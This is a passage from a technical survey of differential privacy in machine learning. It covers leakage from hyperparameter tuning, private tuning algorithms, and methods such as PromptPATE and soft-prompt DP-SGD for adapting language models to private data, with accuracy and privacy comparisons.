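| 2 | 3.59 | 1.00–1.41 | 0.91–1.19 | 2.36 |
| 4 | 6.79 | 1.91–2.13 | 1.74–1.99 | 4.68 |

With normal training and scoring, the attacks found less leakage than the ε for even a single run allows. Letting the attacker choose the score made little difference, probably because the score depends only on a model that is already private. The measured leakage clearly exceeded the one-run ε only when the extra record was the sole training example. Part of the shortfall in normal training comes from the other images, whose gradients make the extra record harder to detect. An audit gives only a lower bound on leakage, so a better attack might find more.

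Xiang and colleagues also lowered the bound itself. They describe a DP-SGD run by its whole trade-off curve, which gives an attacker's lowest possible miss rate at each false-alarm rate. A single (ε, δ) pair or a Rényi bound discards part of this information. Over many steps, the curve approaches the one for telling apart two overlapping bell curves, which lets them limit the change in f′ more tightly. For a geometric search that averages 100 runs, each with ε = 2 and using all the data at every step, the bound on the search's ε falls from 5.06 to 3.84. An idealised attack on the same search demonstrated an ε of 2.21, so the true ε lies between 2.21 and 3.84. They suspect a more harmful scoring rule would narrow the gap, but they don't know which rule is worst. When training uses random batches, the bell-curve description is an approximation, so the improved figures are less rigorous for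 short runs.

### Cheaper and more flexible searches

Owners often need a certain accuracy and want the smallest ε that achieves it, so they also want to tune the noise level. *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) allows candidates with different privacy budgets. If the winning candidate has budget εᵢ, the whole search has a total ε of 2εᵢ plus a small constant ε₀, even if it also ran and compared candidates with much larger budgets. The guarantee is "ex post", meaning that the owner learns the final ε only after the search finishes.

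The algorithm first draws a hidden number k from a geometric distribution. It then runs each candidate i with probability e^(−εᵢk), so a large k makes every candidate less likely to run, especially those with a large privacy loss εᵢ. The proof compares a search on one dataset using k with a search on the neighbouring dataset using k + 1. The extra skipping offsets any increase in the other candidates' chances of winning, whatever their privacy losses. The change in k adds ε₀ to the total privacy loss, and the winner adds εᵢ for its own training and another εᵢ for its lower chance of being run.

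A small ε₀ makes the search long, because k is then often large and the algorithm skips most candidates. Suppose one in ten runs of a candidate produces a good model, and the owner wants a 90% chance of finding one. Under Ghazi and colleagues' formula, listing that candidate about 600 times is enough if ε₀ equals the candidate's budget, but halving ε₀ raises the number to about 12,000.

For DP-SGD they proved a Rényi version with an extra term that grows logarithmically with the number of candidates. They compared it with a method that starts at a small budget and doubles it until the model is good enough, using Papernot and Steinke's search at each level. To reach 60% accuracy on MNIST, the new method needed an average ε of 0.32 and the doubling method 0.38. On a regression task with Twitter data, the figures were 0.28 and 0.55. These are easy targets, so the results are weak evidence about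 tuning for high accuracy. The method also did much worse than a specialised one on a simple counting task with Gaussian noise, producing about 52 estimates on the same budget, compared with about 270.

Koskela and Kulkarni reduce the privacy loss from tuning by searching on a random tenth of the data. This leaves most people's records out of the search, and each trial run takes less computation. When they train the final model with DP-SGD, they scale up the learning rate from the search in proportion to the size of the dataset. On three image datasets and one set of film reviews, this method gave better accuracy than Papernot and Steinke's search at the same total ε. It also needed about a sixth as many gradient computations when the search averaged 15 runs, and about an eighth as many at 45. The saving depends on the settings carrying over to the larger dataset. The scaling rule failed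 for Adam, where leaving the learning rate unchanged worked better.

### Reporting ε for one run

The tempered sigmoid paper leaves the hyperparameter search out of its ε. Xiang and colleagues describe this practice as still common and cite De and colleagues' image classifiers as another example.

The main argument for this practice is that tuning seems to leak little in realistic conditions. Xiang and colleagues conclude from their audits that counting only one run may be safe in practice, though it isn't rigorous. Researchers also have no good alternative for results they already have. They usually search over a fixed grid or adjust settings by hand, and Papernot and Steinke's bound covers neither. Composition covers both, but after hundreds of runs it would give an ε too large to mean anything. Leaving out the privacy loss from tuning also harms nobody when the data is a public benchmark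 such as MNIST.

The main argument against leaving out the search is that differential privacy should limit leakage for every dataset and every attacker, and the ε of one run doesn't set that limit for the whole search. In the strongest audit, a search whose runs each had ε = 4 had an overall ε of at least 4.68. The reassuring audits tested searches with a random, secret number of runs, so they are weaker evidence about the fixed grids and manual adjustments that researchers use. Leaving out the search also distorts comparisons between methods, because a method that needs a hundred trials to work well looks as private as one that works at its default settings. A hospital that adopted the first method would have to run those trials on its patients' records, unless settings from public data worked.

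Papernot and Steinke suggest reporting one figure for the final run and another for the whole search. In the example of 100 noisy steps, the figures would be 2.5 for the run and 4.4 for a Poisson search averaging ten runs.

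## Can a language model be adapted to private data through its prompt?

Private prompts can adapt a language model to simple classification tasks with little loss of accuracy. They protect the private examples from people who query the model, but the company that runs a commercial model still sees every example. A data owner who can run an open model usually gets higher accuracy by fine-tuning it with DP-SGD, and no other company sees the data.

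### How the examples leak

A prompt often consists of an instruction and a few examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. The model learns the task from the examples without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. A company might use real customer records as examples and let the public query the prompted model. Users never see the prompt, but the model's answers depend on it.

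Duan and colleagues measured the leak with a membership inference attack on Babbage, one of the smaller GPT-3 models. They built 100 prompts, each with a single labelled example from dbpedia, a collection of encyclopedia extracts sorted into 14 topics. For each prompt, the attacker asked the model to classify the example in the prompt and 50 others. The attacker then ranked these candidates by the probability the model gave to the correct topic, as in the simplest attacks on trained models.

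The attack's average AUC was 0.84. AUC is the probability that the real example ranks above another candidate chosen at random, so random guessing gives 0.5. At 0.84, an average of about eight of the 50 other candidates rank above the real example. The attacker can rule out most candidates but often can't be sure which one is real.

The leak varies a lot between tasks. *Private PoEtry* (Romijnders, Derakhshani et al., 2026) attacked Qwen3-4B, a newer open model, with an AUC of only 0.57 on dbpedia but 0.94 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Attackers do much better when they can add their own examples to the prompt. *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski et al., 2026) raised the average AUC from 0.73 to 0.96 this way against a model that classifies table rows from examples.

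### Training a soft prompt with DP-SGD

PromptDPSGD, the first of two defences from Duan and colleagues, applies DP-SGD to a soft prompt. It places the same trainable vectors before every private example, runs the frozen model and updates only those vectors, using clipped, noisy gradients. Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, users can then send any number of queries without further privacy loss. A variant of the soft prompt, called a prefix, also inserts trainable vectors at every layer.

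On RoBERTa-base, a text model with 125 million parameters, a soft prompt of ten vectors has fewer than 10,000 parameters. With a batch of 1,024 and a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in the averaged gradient would be about 0.1 times the clipping norm, compared with 11 times for the full model. The comparison also includes LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's layers. Accuracy at ε = 8 was as follows:

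| Task | Soft prompt (under 10,000 parameters) | Prefix (under 100,000) | LoRA (1.2 million) | Full fine-tuning (125 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sst2: is a film review positive? | 92.3% | 92.0% | 93.0% | 85.9% |
| qnli: does a sentence answer a question? | 84.1% | 87.2% | 88.6% | 84.8% |
| qqp: do two questions mean the same? | 81.5% | 82.6% | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| mnli: does one sentence follow from another? | 75.2% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 83.3% |

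LoRA was more accurate than soft prompts on all four tasks, even though soft prompts were trained with less noise. Full fine-tuning beat soft prompts by about eight points on mnli. Little of that gap comes from privacy, because soft prompts trail by 7.7 points even without it. Ten vectors are probably too few to teach this model a hard task.

The 85.9% accuracy for full fine-tuning on sst2, which makes soft prompts appear better, is probably an error or the result of poor tuning. Full fine-tuning reaches 91.9% at ε = 3 in the same paper, and a looser privacy guarantee should not lower accuracy.

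Soft prompts have the practical advantage of being small. One takes up about 40 kilobytes, compared with 500 megabytes for a fine-tuned copy of the model. The difference is smaller with LoRA, whose added matrices need only about 5 megabytes. Soft prompts also let a server process requests for different tasks in one batch.

Soft prompts can also fail on smaller datasets. *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues, 2024) trained a soft prompt on 5,400 questions to classify them into six types. It reached 54.5% accuracy at ε = 8, while LoRA reached 93.9% on the same model. On another task, which had two classes, the soft prompt did no better than guessing.

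### A noisy vote among prompts

PromptDPSGD needs gradients, which commercial models generally don't provide. PromptPATE, the second defence, needs only the model's text answers. It adapts PATE, a method that Papernot and other researchers introduced in 2017, and replaces PATE's separately trained models with separate prompts:

1. The owner writes 200 "teacher" prompts with the same instruction and puts a different private example in each.
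2. The owner runs up to 500 unlabelled public texts through the model with every teacher prompt. Each prompt contributes one vote, for the class the model finds most likely.
3. For each text, the algorithm adds a little noise to the highest vote count. If the result is below a threshold, usually 180 votes, it discards the text.
4. For the remaining texts, it adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 votes to every count. The class with the highest noisy count becomes the label.
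5. The owner tries the newly labelled texts as examples in a prompt, measures each prompt's accuracy on other newly labelled texts and keeps the best. Users query only this "student" prompt.

The last step adds no privacy loss because it uses only public texts and labels that are already differentially private. Choosing the prompt by its accuracy on the private examples would have been a hyperparameter search with its own privacy loss.

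A label uses little of the privacy budget when the teachers strongly agree on it. Each private example is in only one teacher prompt, so changing it moves at most one vote. Suppose the vote is 190 to 10 between two classes. The noise reverses the result about once in ten billion tries, and this stays about as rare if one vote moves, so the label reveals almost nothing about any single example. With a vote of 105 to 95, the majority class wins 64% of the time, and moving one vote lowers this to 61%. Labels for such contested texts use far more of the privacy budget, so the algorithm discards them.

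Under this accounting, the reported ε depends on the vote counts. In most of the experiments, the noise in the consensus check had a standard deviation of only one vote. With a threshold of 180, a text with exactly 180 votes for its top class then passes half the time, and one with 179 votes passes 16% of the time. Revealing the outcome for that one text would give an ε of at least 1.1, whereas Duan and colleagues report totals below 0.3 for whole runs. The true privacy loss is therefore larger than reported if any text came this close to the threshold and outsiders learn which texts failed the check.

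The next table gives accuracy with δ = 10^−6. Zero-shot means a prompt with an instruction and no examples, and the non-private prompt uses the best of 200 private examples.

| Private data and model | Zero-shot | Non-private prompt | PromptPATE, public texts from the same source | PromptPATE, public texts from another source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sst2, Babbage | 76.3% | 93.8% | 88.8% (ε = 0.178) | 87.2% (ε = 0.187) |
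| agnews (news topics), Babbage | 62.0% | 78.2% | 71.7% (ε = 0.248) | 67.9% (ε = 0.258) |
| trec (question types), Babbage | 40.7% | 58.7% | 52.8% (ε = 0.281) | 50.9% (ε = 0.293) |
| dbpedia, Babbage | 44.2% | 85.6% | 80.3% (ε = 0.194) | 74.6% (ε = 0.203) |
| sst2, Curie (a larger GPT-3) | 82.0% | 95.2% | 92.3% (ε = 0.147) | 92.7% (ε = 0.154) |

With public texts from the same source as the private data, PromptPATE closes 60% to 87% of the accuracy gap between the zero-shot and non-private prompts. The abstract of the final NeurIPS version contains a negligible error. It pairs 92.7% accuracy on sst2 with ε = 0.147, but the paper's results give 92.3% at this ε and 92.7% at ε = 0.154.

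Part of the improvement over zero-shot may come from showing the model any example at all, rather than from the private data. On Babbage, the student prompt usually contains one public text and its label, and a person could have labelled that text by hand. Duan and colleagues did not test a hand-labelled prompt.

The membership attack fails against student prompts, with average AUCs between 0.48 and 0.52. The attack's failure is weak evidence of privacy because a student prompt contains no private text.

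PromptPATE reached 95.7% on sst2 and 90.9% on dbpedia with an early version of Claude and 400 teacher prompts, at a reported ε below 0.05. But Claude scored 92.7% and 88.0% without any examples, so the private prompt added only about three points on each, compared with 12 and 36 points on Babbage.

### The provider sees the private examples

PromptPATE sends every private example to the model's provider inside a teacher prompt. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this and assume the provider is trustworthy. They suggest that companies could restrict by contract how their data is used. *How to prompt LLMs with private data?* (Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2024) still lists protection against a malicious provider as future work.

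Two of the four original authors, Adam Dziedzic and Franziska Boenisch, later argued with Hanke and colleagues that owners should use open models instead of closed ones. Of the four methods for closed models that they studied, only DP-OPT is designed to keep the private examples from the provider. The owner uses an open model to generate a private prompt and sends the provider only the finished prompt. An owner who can run that model could also fine-tune it privately and send nothing. With all four methods, the provider sees users' queries, which differential privacy doesn't protect.

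Hanke and colleagues also compared accuracy and cost, including training and 10,000 queries:

| Method and model | ε | sst2 | trec | mpqa (opinion phrases) | Disaster messages | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptPATE, Claude 2.1 | under 0.3 | 95.7% | 79.3% | 92.1% | 71.0% | $54 |
| DP-OPT, GPT-3 Davinci | 8 | 92.2% | 68.7% | 85.8% | 78.9% | $8 |
| LoRA, RoBERTa-large | 8 | 93.6% | 93.9% | 87.7% | 81.8% | $4 |
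| LoRA, Vicuna 7B | 8 | 94.8% | 97.3% | 87.8% | 81.3% | $15 |

LoRA on Vicuna, an open model, has the best average, 90.3% against 84.5% for PromptPATE on Claude. But PromptPATE on Claude scores higher on both sentiment tasks, sst2 and mpqa, with a much stricter privacy guarantee. At small ε, the study compared LoRA on Vicuna only with PromptPATE on the much smaller Babbage. LoRA scored higher on three of the four tasks at ε = 0.1, and PromptPATE scored higher on the fourth, mpqa, until about ε = 0.6. The case for open models is therefore strong when the provider must not see the data or when the owner can accept a moderate ε, but weaker when ε must be very small. PromptPATE hardly benefits from an ε above 0.3, because its final prompt holds only a few examples.

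*Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (2025) presents *POST*, a method in which the owner privately tunes a soft prompt on a small compressed model and then transfers it to the large one using public data. The large model with the transferred prompt was more accurate than the small one. The provider never received the private dataset, though it must still accept soft prompts.

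The original experiments covered only classification, and Hanke and colleagues extended both methods to longer text. At ε = 8, a soft prompt for summarising chats scored 37.4 on Rouge-L, a measure of overlap with human summaries, and LoRA scored 39.1 on the same model. The soft prompt needed about 10% as many parameters as the model to generate text well, compared with 0.1% for classification, so it lost much of its size advantage. In answering questions about documents, the extended PromptPATE scored 31.7 on a similar overlap measure with a seven-billion-parameter model, while LoRA scored 64.2 with a one-billion-parameter model.

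### Public texts and public pretraining

PromptPATE also needs public texts that resemble the private ones. On Babbage, taking them from another source lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 5.7 points. Wahdany and colleagues removed this requirement for tables by generating random rows within each column's permitted range, though ordinary text has no such ranges. Averaged over five datasets, where guessing gives 50%, their method reached 71.2% at ε = 10, compared with 68.6% for PromptPATE with real public rows. At ε = 1, PromptPATE with real rows did better, at 61.3% against 55.6%.

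A larger dispute concerns the language model's original training data. Private adaptation works well largely because the model has already learned so much from that data. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that researchers have privately fine-tuned pretrained language models with only modest losses. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini object in *Position* (2022) that data scraped from the web may deserve protection too, and that calling the resulting models private could erode trust in differential privacy. They also doubt that standard benchmarks represent sensitive fields such as medicine, which public web data may cover poorly. Because the largest models are too big for most users to run, relying on them can mean handing private data to another company.

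Duan and colleagues respond only to the first objection, by limiting their claim to the data in the prompt and leaving private pretraining to others. Using a model pretrained with differential privacy, such as VaultGemma, would address that objection, but the model would be much less accurate than one pretrained without it.

Public benchmarks may also appear in a model's pretraining data, which would inflate the results. Hanke and colleagues checked for this by using LoRA on a Pythia model, whose known training data excludes their classification datasets. The model still averaged 89.4% at ε = 8. Outside researchers can't run the same check on GPT-3 or Claude.

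Pretraining might weaken protection for the private examples. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) attacked private prefixes at ε = 8. The attacks had an average AUC of 0.90 when the private texts resembled the pretraining data and 0.63 when they did not. Texts taken from the pretraining data itself leaked no more than new texts that resembled it, so resemblance alone was enough to increase leakage.

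But the size of this effect is doubtful. At ε = 0.1, an attack that detects only membership can reach an AUC of at most about 0.53, yet the same attack averaged 0.75 against full fine-tuning on the familiar kinds of text. Either the training did not meet its stated privacy guarantee, or the attack detected something other than membership, such as a difference between the member and non-member texts. A simpler attack on the prefixes found a much smaller difference, with an AUC of 0.55 compared with 0.50.

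### Private prompting with newer models

PromptPATE would run on any current commercial model, since it needs only text answers. But strong models already do well on standard classification tasks without examples, so it can add little. Private examples matter most when the model can't work out the task from an instruction, and in those tasks the examples are harder to protect. Romijnders and colleagues tested this by giving random invented names to pictures, so that a model could learn the names only from the examples. With four examples, accuracy fell from 89% without privacy to 35% at ε = 1, but with 20 examples it fell only to 79%.

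Their method puts each example in a separate prompt, adds up the clipped log-probabilities of each possible answer and picks an answer at random, favouring high totals. This keeps information about the model's confidence that a vote discards. With eight examples from dbpedia on Qwen3-4B at ε = 4, it reached 87.3%, compared with 46.3% for a noisy vote and 71.2% for an instruction with no examples. The method needs access to the model's probabilities. Its guarantee covers a single answer, so each further answer based on the same examples uses more of the privacy budget, whereas PromptPATE's student prompt can answer further queries without using more.

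*DP-ES* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite whole prompts and uses the private data only to give each prompt a noisy accuracy score. Its prompts reached 88.1% accuracy on GSM8K at ε below 1, while DP-OPT averaged 49.5%, with very uneven results between runs. The private data probably contributed little, so the high accuracy mainly shows that a strong model can write good prompts without seeing the data. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, but the paper's settings add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. If one prompt is right 90% of the time and another 80%, the better one gets the higher noisy score only about 53% of the time.

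Many current systems search a database for the examples most relevant to each query instead of using a fixed prompt. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (2026) explains that existing private methods often pick examples at random, which lowers the privacy loss, and that a targeted search gives up this benefit. In *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search*, Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot (2025) keep a running total of the privacy loss for the records the search selects, to keep it within a fixed budget. Their method beat earlier private ones at classifying texts and answering questions about documents.

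A single image takes up hundreds of tokens, and protecting each token separately soon exhausts the privacy budget. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) therefore applies the protection to the model's internal activations.
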